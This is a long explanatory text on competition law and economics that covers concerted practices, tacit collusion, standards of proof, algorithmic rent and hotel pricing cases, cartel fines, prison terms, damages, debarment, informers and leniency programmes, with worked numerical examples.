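The European Union's treaty prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a 1972 case about dye manufacturers, the Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination that stops short of an agreement but knowingly replaces the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Firms may still adapt to what they see rivals doing. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1993, the Court held that parallel price announcements were not proof of coordination unless coordination was the only plausible explanation for them.

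European law is stricter once firms have been in contact. If a company receives a competitor's confidential plans and stays in the market, the Court presumes that it uses them. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), Dutch mobile operators had met once to discuss cutting dealers' commissions, and the Court held that one meeting could be enough. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts. An agency that knew about the message and did nothing to distance itself could be treated as a participant, but the Court did not accept the sending of the message as proof that every agency had read it.

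An exchange of information can therefore be an offence by itself. In a 2024 case about Portuguese banks that had told one another their intended lending terms, the Court held that such an exchange could be unlawful even without proof that borrowers had paid more. American courts generally assess information exchanges under the rule of reason, or treat them as evidence of a wider price-fixing agreement. The European Commission has also objected to public announcements, including those of container shipping lines, but European law still does not prohibit purely tacit collusion.

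### Could tacit collusion be banned?

Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, conceded that interdependent pricing was undesirable but objected to banning it on practical grounds. In a passage quoted by Chassang and Ortner, he argued that a court cannot sensibly order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". A petrol station thinks about the station opposite whether it is raising or cutting its price. An order to ignore the rival would therefore forbid ordinary competition too, and an order to charge a particular price would make the judge a price regulator.

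The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013) that courts could fine firms instead of issuing such orders. Firms would be liable for sustaining prices above the competitive level through mutual understanding, whether or not they had talked, so F in the stability condition would no longer be zero for tacit colluders. Kaplow also thought the present law is misdirected. Ten firms may need meetings to keep a price up, while two can do it by watching each other. A rule based on communication is therefore weakest in concentrated markets, where collusion may be easiest to sustain.

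His reply deals with the remedy better than with the proof. A court would still have to determine whether high prices came from tacit collusion, high costs, or customers who rarely shop around. A manager can easily obey a rule against telephoning competitors, but may not know when a profitable price becomes unlawful. Posner had argued in 1969 that the Sherman Act could cover tacit collusion, but by 2015 he had changed his mind, writing that it was not a violation "and probably shouldn't be".

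### How sure a court must be

Chassang and Ortner express standards of proof as odds. Let H be harmful conduct, L lawful conduct and η the evidence before the court. After seeing the evidence, the court's odds of guilt are

Λ = P(H | η)/P(L | η) = [P(H)/P(L)] × [P(η | H)/P(η | L)].

The first bracket is the odds of guilt before considering the evidence. The second is how much more likely the evidence is if the firms are guilty than if they are innocent. An ordinary civil case requires Λ of at least 1, meaning that guilt is at least as likely as innocence. "Clear and convincing evidence" corresponds to about 2, and proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial to about 10. These numbers roughly match the answers federal judges in New York gave in a survey, although the judges' answers varied. Chassang and Ortner think civil antitrust plaintiffs in practice have to meet a standard closer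 to 2.

Suppose that 1,000 industries have parallel prices and that firms in 100 of them have made an agreement. A suspicious pattern appears in 80 of the guilty industries (80%) and 90 of the innocent ones (10%), so the odds of an agreement when the pattern appears, Λ, are 80/90, or about 0.89. The pattern alone would not be enough even for a civil case. For a criminal conviction, the evidence would have to be 90 times as likely under guilt as under innocence. A recorded conversation about prices might meet that standard. If tacit collusion produces the same parallel prices as an agreement, the prices alone barely change the odds. Safe tests, which competitive firms almost always pass, would reduce the 90 false alarms, but failing one would not show how the firms had coordinated.

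Judges also have to understand the evidence. J. Thomas Rosch, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in 2009 that complex economic analysis had decided few appeals, if any, in America or Europe, and that a company's own emails were more persuasive.

A lower threshold would catch more cartels, but it could also discourage useful conduct. A firm might hesitate to match a rival's discount or join a legitimate industry body if it could be taken to court over the resulting pattern. In analysing standards of proof, Kaplow therefore weighs the loss of beneficial behaviour against the deterrence of harmful behaviour. The formula also implies that if the law deterred all collusion, the prior odds would fall to zero and no evidence could justify a penalty. Firms might then start colluding again. Chassang and Ortner suggest that enforcement could therefore alternate between strict and lenient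 periods.

### Cooperation that the law allows

Employees who bargain together raise the price of their labour, and Parliament once punished them for it. Congress exempted unions from antitrust law in 1914 because it did not expect individual workers to compete with one another on wages when facing a large employer. The exemption does not extend to independent businesses. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against Washington lawyers who had refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city paid them more. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines, by contrast, allow some self-employed people in a position similar to employees, such as platform couriers, to bargain collectively.

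Competitors can also share the cost of research that none of them would fund alone. Under a 1984 US statute, courts judge joint research under the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government in advance are liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. The statute does not allow them to fix the price of what they later sell.

Sometimes a joint price is part of a new product. American composers and publishers sold broadcasters a single licence covering millions of songs, so they did not compete on the price of each song within it. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court refused to treat the licence as illegal per se because thousands of separate negotiations would have been impractical, and the composers could still license their songs individually.

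EU law allows an agreement that restricts competition if it improves production, distribution or technology, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains no unnecessary restrictions, and leaves substantial competition in the market. The Commission used this exception in 1999 to approve an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. Buyers lost some cheap machines but would save on electricity, and the manufacturers still competed on price.

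### Pricing software used by competitors

In 2015 the US Justice Department prosecuted a seller of posters on Amazon who had agreed with competitors to coordinate prices through algorithms. The software carried out an agreement that people had made. The law is less settled when competitors separately buy pricing software from the same supplier. Lawyers compare this arrangement to a wheel, with the supplier as the hub and its customers as the spokes. Each contract with the supplier may be lawful, so the plaintiff also has to prove an agreement among the customers, which lawyers call the rim.

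RealPage, a Texas company that recommends rents to landlords, became the main test. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that two of the company's products collected confidential data on applications, new leases and renewals from landlords and used them to recommend rents to competing landlords. It also alleges that built-in rules, called guardrails, tended to push rents up, and that landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings RealPage hosted. Landlords were free to reject a recommendation, so the government had to argue that they had agreed to share data and align their pricing methods rather than to charge a specific rent.

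The government sued RealPage in August 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025, which a judge approved the following May (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). With limited exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competitors' confidential data when generating rent recommendations. It may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Its existing models cannot estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. Any limits on price changes must restrict increases as much as decreases, and a court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years. Newsday reported that RealPage paid the government no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

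Renters received more from their own lawsuits. RealPage and dozens of landlords agreed to pay $359,925,000, according to a notice from the renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026). The defendants denied the allegations, and a court gave the settlements final approval in October 2026 without deciding whether anyone had colluded. The largest dispute over pricing software has therefore led to payments and new restrictions, but no trial judgment on what counts as an agreement.

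Two hotel cases have gone further on that question. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim that Las Vegas hotels colluded through shared pricing software. The trial judge had compared the software to a lawyer who learns from every client without passing on their secrets. In July 2026 another appeals court revived a similar case against Atlantic City casino-hotels that used the same software. Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* attributes the different outcomes to the facts alleged rather than a disagreement about the law. The Atlantic City plaintiffs claimed that the software used each hotel's private data to advise the others, that the hotels accepted about 90% of its recommendations, and that room rates rose while occupancy fell. The court let the case proceed without requiring them to explain first how the program worked.

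*Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* (Chen, 2026) describes a California lawsuit against Yardi, a competitor of RealPage, that failed after the plaintiffs obtained the source code and could not show that the software shared confidential information between landlords. Harrington sees an opportunity in such access because a court, which cannot read a manager's thoughts, can examine an algorithm and run it to see how it would respond to a rival's price cut. Such testing could matter if algorithms learn to keep prices high without being told to, as some have done in simulations.

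State legislators have tried to reduce the need to prove an agreement. New York's law, in force since December 2025, treats landlords as having made an unlawful agreement if they use rent recommendations from software that combines several owners' data, even if all the data are public. Connecticut's ban covers only rent software that uses competitors' nonpublic data. California's law applies beyond housing and prohibits coercing others into adopting a common algorithm's prices. It also frees plaintiffs under the state's antitrust statute from having to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. Colorado's legislature passed a bill on rent algorithms in 2025, but the governor vetoed it.

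On 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred New York's attorney general from enforcing the state's broad provision against landlords. She held that the software's recommendations were commercial speech, and that the provision probably restricted too much of it because it did not distinguish public from private data. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) reports that she called the decision a "close call". The attorney general has asked her to reconsider. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) explains that private plaintiffs can still sue under the provision, and that a separate ban on helping landlords avoid competition remains in force. New Jersey has passed its own law, which takes effect in July 2027.

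Most of these measures target shared data or a common supplier, but software can raise prices without either. Chen cites research on online sellers of over-the-counter medicines, some of whom updated their prices much more often than others. A retailer that reprices hourly can undercut one that reprices weekly before the slower firm can respond. The slower firm then gains little from cutting its price and may stop trying, which lets both charge more. Neither has agreed to anything, and the faster firm isn't punishing its rival for breaking an understanding, so this conduct is not collusion in either the economic or the legal sense.

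## Punishment: fines, prison, damages and exclusion

Economists usually start their analysis of punishment from Gary Becker's 1968 argument that an offender compares the gain from a crime with the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Justice Wigney reasoned similarly when he sentenced a waste company in the Federal Court of Australia's *Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions v Bingo Industries Pty Ltd* (2024), saying that cartel fines must be too high to pass for "an acceptable cost of doing business". How high a fine must be depends on whether it has to make the cartel unprofitable or only unstable.

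### Two thresholds for a fine

Take again the two firms that share a cartel profit of 100 per period and have a discount factor of 0.6. Suppose that the authorities have a 15% chance of catching them in any period, so ρ = 0.15. Each firm earns 50 per period from the cartel, and collusion stops paying when the expected fine is larger than that:

0.15F > 50, or F > 333.

The cartel breaks up at a much lower fine. By the stability condition, neither firm wants to cheat as long as

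0.6(50 − 0.15F)/0.4 ≥ 50, or F ≤ 111.

At a fine of 200, for example, each firm expects to pay 30 per period and keep 20, so both gain from the cartel. But staying in is worth only 20/0.4 = 50, while undercutting brings in 100 − 30 = 70, so each firm would rather cheat and knows that the other would too.

Both thresholds rest on the assumptions of the basic model, including that firms resume colluding after paying a fine, and both assume that firms care only about average outcomes. The lower threshold also depends on the firms' discount factor, which no authority can observe. For firms with a discount factor of 0.9, the lower threshold rises to 296, so an authority that set its fines just above 111 would break up only the impatient cartels.

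A fine of 333 is 6.7 times what a member earns in one period, but an authority can charge that much without taking 6.7 times everything the cartel ever earned. If the period is a year, a cartel with a 15% yearly risk of discovery runs for 6.7 years on average before the authorities catch it. A fine of 50 for each of those years would also average 333. Deterring firms that care less about distant payments takes a larger fine, but much of the 6.7 multiple reflects how long the cartel lasts.

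### How often authorities catch cartels

In 1991, Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard used 184 price-fixing cases that the US government had brought between 1961 and 1988 to estimate a cartel's chance of being caught in a given year. They knew roughly when each conspiracy had started and how long it had lasted. If caught cartels last about seven years on average, the yearly chance is about one in seven. Their full statistical model gave 13% to 17%. Emmanuel Combe, Constance Monnier and Renaud Legal (2008) applied the method to cartels that the European Commission had punished since 1969 and got about 13%.

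Neither sample includes cartels that were never caught. Suppose half of all cartels leave traces and have a 15% chance of being caught each year, while the other half leave none and are never caught. Researchers who study convictions would see only the first half and estimate 15%, although the average across all cartels is 7.5%. For this reason, Bryant and Eckard presented their estimate as an upper limit.

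Peter Ormosi (2014) used a technique that biologists use to count fish to estimate what share of cartels the European Commission had found. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. Ormosi treated firms that the Commission caught more than once as marked fish that had been caught again, and concluded that it had found less than a fifth of cartels. His method has a weakness, since a firm that has paid one fine may become more careful or attract more attention.

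### How much cartels raise prices

Since 1987, American judges have used an estimate that price-fixing gains the firm 10% of the selling price on average. The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for tougher enforcement, has urged the US Sentencing Commission to reconsider that number. The economist John Connor and the lawyer Robert Lande tested the 10% estimate in *How High Do Cartels Raise Prices* by collecting published estimates from several hundred cartel episodes. The median overcharge, the amount by which a cartel raises the price above its competitive level, was about 25%.

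By 2014, Connor's collection had grown to more than 2,000 overcharge estimates, with a median of 23% and a mean of 49%. The mean is so much higher because a few very large overcharges pull it up. The estimates also differ in quality. Some compare prices during the cartel with prices before or after it, others compare them with prices in a similar market elsewhere, and some come from experts paid by one side in a lawsuit.

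Marcel Boyer and Rachidi Kotchoni (2015) re-analysed Connor's data. They limited the influence of extreme values and used regressions to correct for differences in method, source and type of cartel. Their corrected mean and median were both about 16%. That is still above the American 10% but only a third of the uncorrected mean, so a deterrent fine based on it would be proportionally smaller.

### How courts and authorities set fines

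Calculating the gain in every case would be slow, so authorities start from sales. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2013) estimated the gain at 10% of sales and doubled it to 20%, because a cartel also harms people who stop buying at the higher price. Judges take 20% of the firm's sales of the affected product over the whole conspiracy and multiply it by a culpability factor, which reflects the firm's record and the seniority of the managers involved, among other things. The resulting fine ranges from 15% to 80% of those sales. The Sherman Act limits a company's fine to $100 million, although prosecutors can ask for twice the gain or twice the victims' loss if they prove the amount to a jury.

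The European Union adopted its current method for setting fines in 2006, after deciding that its earlier guidelines set them too low for large firms in long-running cartels. According to the European Commission's *Fines*, officials take a percentage of the firm's yearly sales of the product, between 15% and 30% for a cartel, and multiply it by the number of years the infringement lasted. They add a one-off "entry fee" of 15% to 25% of a year's sales, which makes up a larger share of the fine for short cartels. The total may not exceed 10% of the firm's worldwide turnover in the year before the decision.

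Cartels that raise prices less sometimes receive harsher penalties. Connor and Werner (2019) compared 105 international bidding rings with 204 ordinary price-fixing cartels, leaving out those that had outside help. Median penalties were 128% higher for the rings, even though rings typically raised prices by less.

The European Commission imposed more than €42 billion in antitrust fines between May 2004 and August 2024, and courts upheld about €37 billion, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). These sums include fines on single dominant firms, so they overstate what cartels have paid.

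### Are the fines high enough?

An example shows why economists disagree about this. Suppose a firm sells €100 million of a product each year and belongs to a cartel that raises the price by 16% for four years. The overcharge is about 13.8% of its revenue, or €55 million over the four years. If the Commission sets both the yearly percentage and the entry fee at 16% of annual sales, the fine is €16 million × 4 + €16 million = €80 million.

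That is more than the gain, but the firm may never pay it. At a 13% yearly risk, the chance of discovery within four years is 43%, which makes the expected fine about €34 million. The Commission can also open an investigation up to five years after a cartel ends, according to its *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law*. If the 13% risk continues for those five years, the chance of discovery rises to 71% and the expected fine to €57 million, slightly more than the gain. These calculations ignore interest and early discovery, and the true risk is probably below 13%.

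Published studies are similarly divided on whether fines are high enough to deter cartels. In 2011 Combe and Monnier compared the European Commission's fines with estimated gains and concluded that most were too low. Boyer, Kotchoni and two colleagues replied in 2015 that a good share of recent fines were already high enough. They used lower estimates of overcharges and treated discovery as a risk that firms run every year, rather than once in the life of the cartel.

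The 10% cap lowers the fine for a specialised firm. If the firm sells only the product in the example, its fine cannot exceed €10 million, which is less than the overcharge it collected in one year. A conglomerate with the same cartel sales could pay the full €80 million.

The cap of 10% of turnover limited one of the fines in the Delivery Hero case of June 2025. Delivery Hero and Glovo, two food delivery companies, had agreed not to recruit each other's staff, exchanged confidential plans and divided national markets between them. The European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 2 June 2025* explains that officials based the fines on average sales for 2019 to 2021, counting only part of those sales for periods when the companies had colluded less. Glovo's fine exceeded the cap, so officials reduced it to 10% of the company's turnover. They then cut both fines by 10% because the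 companies had settled. Delivery Hero owed €223.3 million and Glovo €105.7 million, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission fines Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million*. Glovo's fine implies a worldwide turnover of about €1.17 billion.

Discounts for cooperation can be much larger. In November 2026 the Commission fined the fragrance makers Givaudan, Firmenich and IFF €471.9 million for coordinating their dealings with Unilever. PYMNTS's *EU Fines Fragrance Giants $516.5 Million Over Unilever Cartel* (2026) reports that all three received the 10% settlement discount and further reductions of 20% to 50% for helping investigators. But British authorities fined them another £85 million, and American customers have sued. A firm in an international cartel can face penalties in several countries, so a fine that looks too small in one country may be part of a large enough total.

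If fines deterred collusion well, firms that had paid one would rarely collude again. Connor (2010) counted 389 companies that had taken part in more than one international cartel since 1990, nearly a fifth of the companies in his data. Gregory Werden, Scott Hammond and Belinda Barnett, all current or former US Justice Department officials, disputed that these were repeat offenders, because many had belonged to several cartels at once, before anyone had punished them. They found no company that the United States had convicted since mid-1999 and then convicted again for a cartel it joined after the first conviction. Their count leaves out offences that were punished only abroad or never discovered, so it cannot establish that punishment stopped companies from colluding again.

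Since 2006, the Commission has been able to add up to 100% to a repeat offender's fine, compared with 50% before, according to Mondaq's *New Commission Guidelines on Fines*.

Raising every fine to the theoretical level could bankrupt a specialised firm, which would hurt workers and lenders who knew nothing about the agreement. At a 43% chance of discovery, the fine in the example would have to be about €130 million to deter, more than a year's sales. Customers might also suffer, because a cartel is easier to sustain with fewer firms. If one of three competitors closes, the discount factor that the remaining two need to sustain a cartel falls from 0.67 to 0.5. The Commission can reduce a fine for a firm that cannot pay, but only if the fine would seriously endanger the business, insolvency would destroy much of the value of its assets, and the social and economic circumstances justify an exception.

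Even a solvent company pays with its shareholders' money, often years after the managers responsible have left. Delivery Hero took control of Glovo in July 2022, as the infringement ended, so its present shareholders bear both fines. Shareholders receive a cartel's profits while it lasts, and the risk of a fine gives them a reason to supervise their managers, but an investor who bought shares after the cartel ended had no chance to do so. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit may care little about a fine imposed after he retires.

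### Prison and bans for managers

Prison punishes the people who made the agreement, and their employer cannot serve the sentence for them. Hammond recalled that executives negotiating with American prosecutors often offered to pay a larger fine in return for less prison time, and never the reverse.

Prison sentences were rare and short even in the United States for most of the Sherman Act's history. Before the sentencing guidelines of 1987, judges imprisoned 39% of individual antitrust offenders, according to *Antitrust Sentencing*. Time served averaged about 45 days across everyone convicted. Congress raised the maximum sentence from one year to three in 1974, when it also made the offence a felony, and to ten in 2004.

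The Justice Department announced that courts had imposed over 1,200% more days in prison in its antitrust cases in the 2025 financial year than in the year before. The increase is so large mostly because the earlier total was so low. Sidley's *New US DOJ Antitrust Leadership Signals More Criminal Prosecutions* (2026) gives more informative figures. The department opened nearly 100 criminal investigations that year, and criminal cases rose by 24%. A programme against collusion in public purchasing has produced 75 guilty pleas and trial convictions. In August 2026 a jury in Oklahoma convicted a highway contractor and two of its employees of fixing prices on publicly funded work (Perlman, *Jury Finds Okla. Highway Contractor Guilty Of Price-Fixing*, 2026).

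Australia's Bingo case combined several penalties. In May 2019 Daniel Tartak, who ran Bingo, Sydney's largest collector of building waste, met the head of a smaller rival, Aussie Skips, in a café. Over five days, mostly in encrypted messages, they agreed to raise skip bin prices by at least 20%. Bingo's average price for its most common bin rose from about A$790 in June to A$940 in July, although a new waste levy may explain part of the increase. By September the arrangement had collapsed, partly because the companies had broken its terms or suspected each other of doing so.

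Each of Bingo's two offences carried a maximum fine of A$40.2 million, based on its turnover. The judge imposed A$15 million for each, after taking off 30% for the company's early guilty plea and cooperation. Aussie Skips had to pay A$3.5 million, according to *Criminal sentences imposed on Bingo, Aussie Skips and their former CEOs*, a statement by Australia's competition authority, the ACCC. Parliament had meanwhile raised the maximum for later offences to the greatest of A$50 million, three times the gain or, where a court cannot determine the gain, 30% of turnover.

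Tartak faced up to ten years in prison for each offence. He was sentenced to two years, to be served in the community with 400 hours of unpaid work, and fined A$100,000. His counterpart received 18 months on similar terms. The judge wanted to warn other executives, but also considered that Tartak had no previous convictions, had strong character references and was unlikely to reoffend. Many price-fixers fit that description, and if courts regularly keep them out of prison, the ten-year maximum will deter few people.

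Both men also lost the right to manage a company for five years. A ban costs the public less than prison and removes the manager from a job in which he could collude again. It is also easier to obtain. Britain made cartel conduct a crime in 2002, but prosecutors have won few cases. In 2015 a jury acquitted two executives accused of fixing the price of steel water tanks, although a third had pleaded guilty. The competition authority has had more success with disqualification, which requires proof only to the civil standard and can last up to 15 years. The authority first secured a disqualification in 2016, against a director of a company that had fixed the price of posters on Amazon.

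In 2007 the consultancy Deloitte asked about 200 British companies what discouraged them from breaking competition law. The companies ranked criminal penalties first and disqualification second, ahead of fines and damages. The ranking reflects what managers say they fear, in a country where hardly any had gone to prison. Nobody has measured how many cartels a longer sentence prevents, partly because countries that introduce prison tend to strengthen their investigations at the same time.

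### Damages for customers

Fines do not compensate the people who overpaid. The fines the European Commission collects go into the EU budget and reduce what member states contribute the following year. Customers have to sue to recover their losses, and the Sherman Act's triple damages give them the strongest incentive to do so.

In the two-firm example, a member that had to pay customers three times its profit for one period would lose 150. That is enough to destabilise the cartel, though not to make it unprofitable. A single firm can owe more, because American courts hold each member liable for the whole cartel's overcharges. If one firm settles for a small sum, the other may owe three times the full 100, less what the first has paid. This puts pressure on the remaining defendants, including any innocent ones, to settle.

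Actual recoveries are far smaller. Connor and Lande's *Not Treble Damages* (2015) compares settlements with estimated overcharges in 71 American cartel cases. Victims recovered their full losses in only 14, and the median settlement was 37% of the loss before any trebling. At that rate, customers in the example would recover 18.5 from each firm instead of 150. These findings depend on overcharge estimates that may be too high, for the reasons Boyer and Kotchoni give. Plaintiffs also accept less when their evidence is weak, so a low settlement may reflect doubt about guilt as well as lenient treatment.

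Direct customers can usually bring these claims in federal courts, but a shopper who bought from a retailer generally has to rely on state law. The rule avoids tracing an overcharge through several resales, but it can leave the claim with a wholesaler who passed the higher price on and lost little.

European law aims to compensate victims for their actual loss, with interest, and lets indirect buyers claim too. Once the Commission has found a cartel, claimants do not have to prove it again in a national court, but they still have to show how much they lost. Judges cannot reduce the award because the company has already paid a fine, so damages add to deterrence, but they also make firms more hesitant to confess.

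### Exclusion from public contracts

Debarment excludes a firm for a fixed period from contracts with a public buyer or a group of buyers. A firm that depends on government work may fear this more than any fine. Idowu and colleagues give two examples from the World Bank, which finances public works in poorer countries. The bank debarred Colas Madagascar for two years for collusion and fraud in an airport project, and L.S.D. Construction & Supplies for four and a half years for collusion and corruption in a rural development project in the Philippines. As a lender, the World Bank cannot imprison anyone or levy a criminal fine, but it can refuse to finance contracts with firms it considers dishonest. Other large development banks generally honour its debarments of more than a year, which makes it harder for a debarred firm to win contracts financed by another lender.

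If the two firms in the example could sell nothing for three periods after being caught, each would lose up to 50 × (0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216), or about 59, in cartel profits, which is equivalent to a modest fine. They would also lose honest contracts over the same period. The burden of exclusion therefore depends on how much a firm relies on public buyers and has little to do with the damage it caused. A road builder may close, while a supplier of office furniture can turn to private customers.

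Debarment also hurts the buyer, because it removes bidders. Excluding one of four regular bidders makes collusion easier for the rest by lowering the minimum discount factor needed to sustain a cartel from 0.75 to 0.67. Excluding a whole ring may leave nobody qualified to do the work. In 2009, Britain's competition authority fined 103 construction firms £129 million for rigging bids. Officials advised public bodies not to exclude these firms automatically, because the practice had been widespread and uninvestigated firms might be no more honest.

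The Procurement Act 2023, in force in most of the United Kingdom since February 2025, is meant to exclude firms according to the risk they pose now. A cartel finding by the competition authority is normally a mandatory ground for exclusion, unless the firm received immunity for reporting the cartel. But before excluding a firm, the public body must also conclude that the circumstances behind the offence are continuing or likely to recur. The firm can argue that it has dismissed those responsible, trained its staff and changed the way it prepares bids. Where a public body only suspects collusion, it may exclude the firm but doesn't have to.

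Ministers can also place a supplier on a central debarment list after an investigation. If they list it on a mandatory ground, public bodies must reject its bids for up to five years, with narrow exceptions. Because the decision is central, town councils do not each have to judge the same evidence, and a firm cannot seek out the least careful buyer. A mistake also does more harm, so the Act allows a supplier to ask a court to suspend its listing, and to apply for removal if it has reformed. Officials then have to decide whether the reforms are real, mostly from documents the supplier wrote.

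## Leniency and rewards for informers

People who took part in a cartel, or worked for someone who did, hold most of the evidence against it. An authority can obtain that evidence by paying informers or forgiving their penalties. Payment is the older method by more than a thousand years.

### Common informers

In 695 King Wihtred of Kent promised half the fine to anyone who informed on a freeman for working on the Sabbath, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam*. From the 14th century, English statutes let members of the public sue for a penalty and keep a share of it. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit, from the Latin for a person who sues for the king as well as for himself. *A "Complete Anachronism"?* (Ziegler, 2025) explains that these "common informers" could sue without having been harmed, and that the outcome bound even the king. Informers enforced many Tudor market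 laws, including those against forestalling and engrossing, because England had no police.

An informer paid by results could also take a bribe to stay silent. Suppose a trader faces a penalty of £20, half of which would go to the informer. If the trader pays him £15 to drop the matter, each is £5 better off than after a conviction. The Crown gets nothing, and the trader can carry on offending.

Parliament tried to stop such deals with an Act of 1576, reprinted in *Alexander's British statutes in force in Maryland* (Maryland State Archives, 1912). The Act required informers to sue in person, and those who settled without a court's consent faced two hours in the pillory and a lifelong ban on informing. An Act of 1589 made informers sue in the county of the offence, so they could no longer extract money from people who feared a distant trial.

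Complaints of blackmail continued until Parliament abolished informers' suits in 1951. Ministers had realised that an informer could sue the government's Festival of Britain for charging admission on Sundays. In the debate, one MP described a man who had made a business of threatening such suits in return for regular payments. Others replied that the fault lay with obsolete laws that Parliament was afraid to repeal. Beck (2000), in *The False Claims Act and the English Eradication of Qui Tam Legislation*, blames the informer's financial interest, which often conflicts with the public interest.

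The United States kept the practice. Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, when contractors were cheating the Union army, and offered half the proceeds to anyone who successfully sued them on the government's behalf. The Act also covered bidding rings. Electrical contractors around Pittsburgh rigged bids for public works in the 1930s and paid $54,000 in criminal fines. A private citizen then sued them and won $315,000, half of it for himself. The Supreme Court upheld the award in *Marcus v. Hess* (1943), although his opponents said he had copied the government's indictment.

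Congress responded within the year by barring suits based on what the government already knew and by cutting the informer's share. Few people sued until Congress relaxed the rules in 1986. The Congressional Research Service puts recoveries at more than $20 billion between 1986 and 2009 and more than $40 billion over the following decade, though most of this came from other kinds of fraud, especially in health care.

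### The first firm to confess

The US Justice Department began offering leniency to companies in 1978. A firm that confessed before an investigation began could receive immunity, but prosecutors could refuse it, so a firm that came forward risked being prosecuted anyway. Only about one firm a year applied.

In 1993 the US Justice Department made immunity automatic for the first firm to report a cartel that prosecutors were not yet investigating. A firm could also qualify after an investigation began, if no other firm had already qualified and prosecutors still lacked the evidence for a likely conviction. Applications rose to about one a month. The department also began protecting directors and employees who confessed along with their company, which mattered to managers who faced prison.

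A firm usually starts by asking for a marker, which reserves its place at the front of the queue. Its lawyer calls the authority, identifies the industry and asks whether immunity is still available. If so, the firm gets a limited time, often about 30 days in the United States, to question its staff and collect documents. It then must hand over the evidence, stop colluding and cooperate until the case ends. A firm that forced others into the cartel cannot qualify, and since 2022 American applicants have also had to report promptly once they discover the offence. Officials suggested in 2025 that they might demand testimony before a grand jury and at trial, according to Mondaq's *In Recent Comments DOJ Antitrust Division Signals No Special Treatment*.

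The European Commission's first leniency notice, in 1996, offered the first firm to come forward a reduction of at least 75% but did not guarantee immunity. A second notice in 2002 guaranteed it to the first firm whose evidence led to an inspection or proved the cartel, and a third in 2006 added markers. Among later firms in Europe, the first to add significant evidence gets 30% to 50% off its fine, the next 20% to 30%, and any others up to 20%. In the United States, later firms have to negotiate a guilty plea.

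Limiting immunity to the first firm that confesses gives each firm a reason to confess before the other. Suppose an authority is investigating two firms, has a 30% chance of convicting them without a confession, and would fine each of them 100. If both stay silent, each expects to pay 30. If only one confesses, it pays nothing and the other pays 100. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first and expects to pay 50. Whatever the other does, each firm expects to pay less by confessing, though both would expect to pay less if they could trust each other to stay silent.

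### The trucks cartel

In January 1997, senior managers of Europe's main truck makers met at a hotel in Brussels. For the next 14 years, their companies coordinated the list prices of medium and heavy trucks. They also agreed on when to introduce the technology required by stricter emission rules, and on passing its cost on to buyers. At first they talked at meetings and trade fairs, but later they mostly exchanged information electronically through their German subsidiaries.

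MAN, a German truck maker, asked the European Commission for immunity in September 2010. Officials inspected the other companies in January 2011, and Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco applied for leniency within weeks. In 2016 the Commission fined four groups €2.93 billion. As Idowu and colleagues relate, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. The Commission reduced Volvo/Renault's fine by 40% for cooperating, Daimler's by 30% and Iveco's by 10%. DAF received only the 10% reduction that all four got for settling. Scania refused to settle, and the Commission fined it €880 million in 2017. The EU's highest court upheld that fine in 2024.

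MAN's confession exposed a cartel that might otherwise have continued, but the case also shows the limits of leniency as a deterrent. The truck makers began colluding six months after the first leniency notice, and none of them confessed for eight years after immunity became automatic. Buyers across Europe sued the manufacturers, including MAN despite its immunity, and in 2023 a British tribunal found that DAF had overcharged Royal Mail and BT by 5%.

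### How immunity affects the stability of a cartel

In the two-firm example, with a cartel profit of 100, a discount factor of 0.6 and a 15% chance of detection, it takes a fine of more than 111 to break up the cartel without leniency. A cheat that reports the cartel and receives immunity keeps the full 100, so staying in pays only if

(50 − 0.15F)/0.4 ≥ 100, or F ≤ 67.

The authority can therefore break up the same cartel with a 40% lower fine, without catching any more cartels. Giancarlo Spagnolo showed in a 2004 paper that rewarding the first firm to report would work even better. If the reporting firm received the other firm's fine, cheating would be worth 100 + F and the cartel would collapse at any fine above 18. The reward should not exceed the fines the other members pay, or firms could form cartels and take turns reporting them for profit.

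Leniency can also make collusion cheaper. Suppose each firm can halve its fine by confessing when it is about to lose the case anyway. A loyal member then expects to pay 0.075F per period, and the fine needed to break the cartel rises to 133, which is higher than without leniency.

Massimo Motta and Michele Polo analysed this problem in 2003 for firms that confess after an investigation has opened. Their argument fits the example if the 15% risk is a 30% chance of an investigation multiplied by a 50% chance that it succeeds. Once both firms race to confess, every investigation succeeds, but each firm has an even chance of immunity, so its expected fine stays at 0.3 × 0.5F = 0.15F. If the authority instead investigates 60% of cartels but convicts only a quarter of those, leniency doubles the expected fine to 0.3F. If it already wins 80% of its investigations and the overall risk is still 15%,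 leniency reduces the expected fine to about 0.09F. Immunity at this stage is therefore most useful to an authority that has trouble proving its cases.

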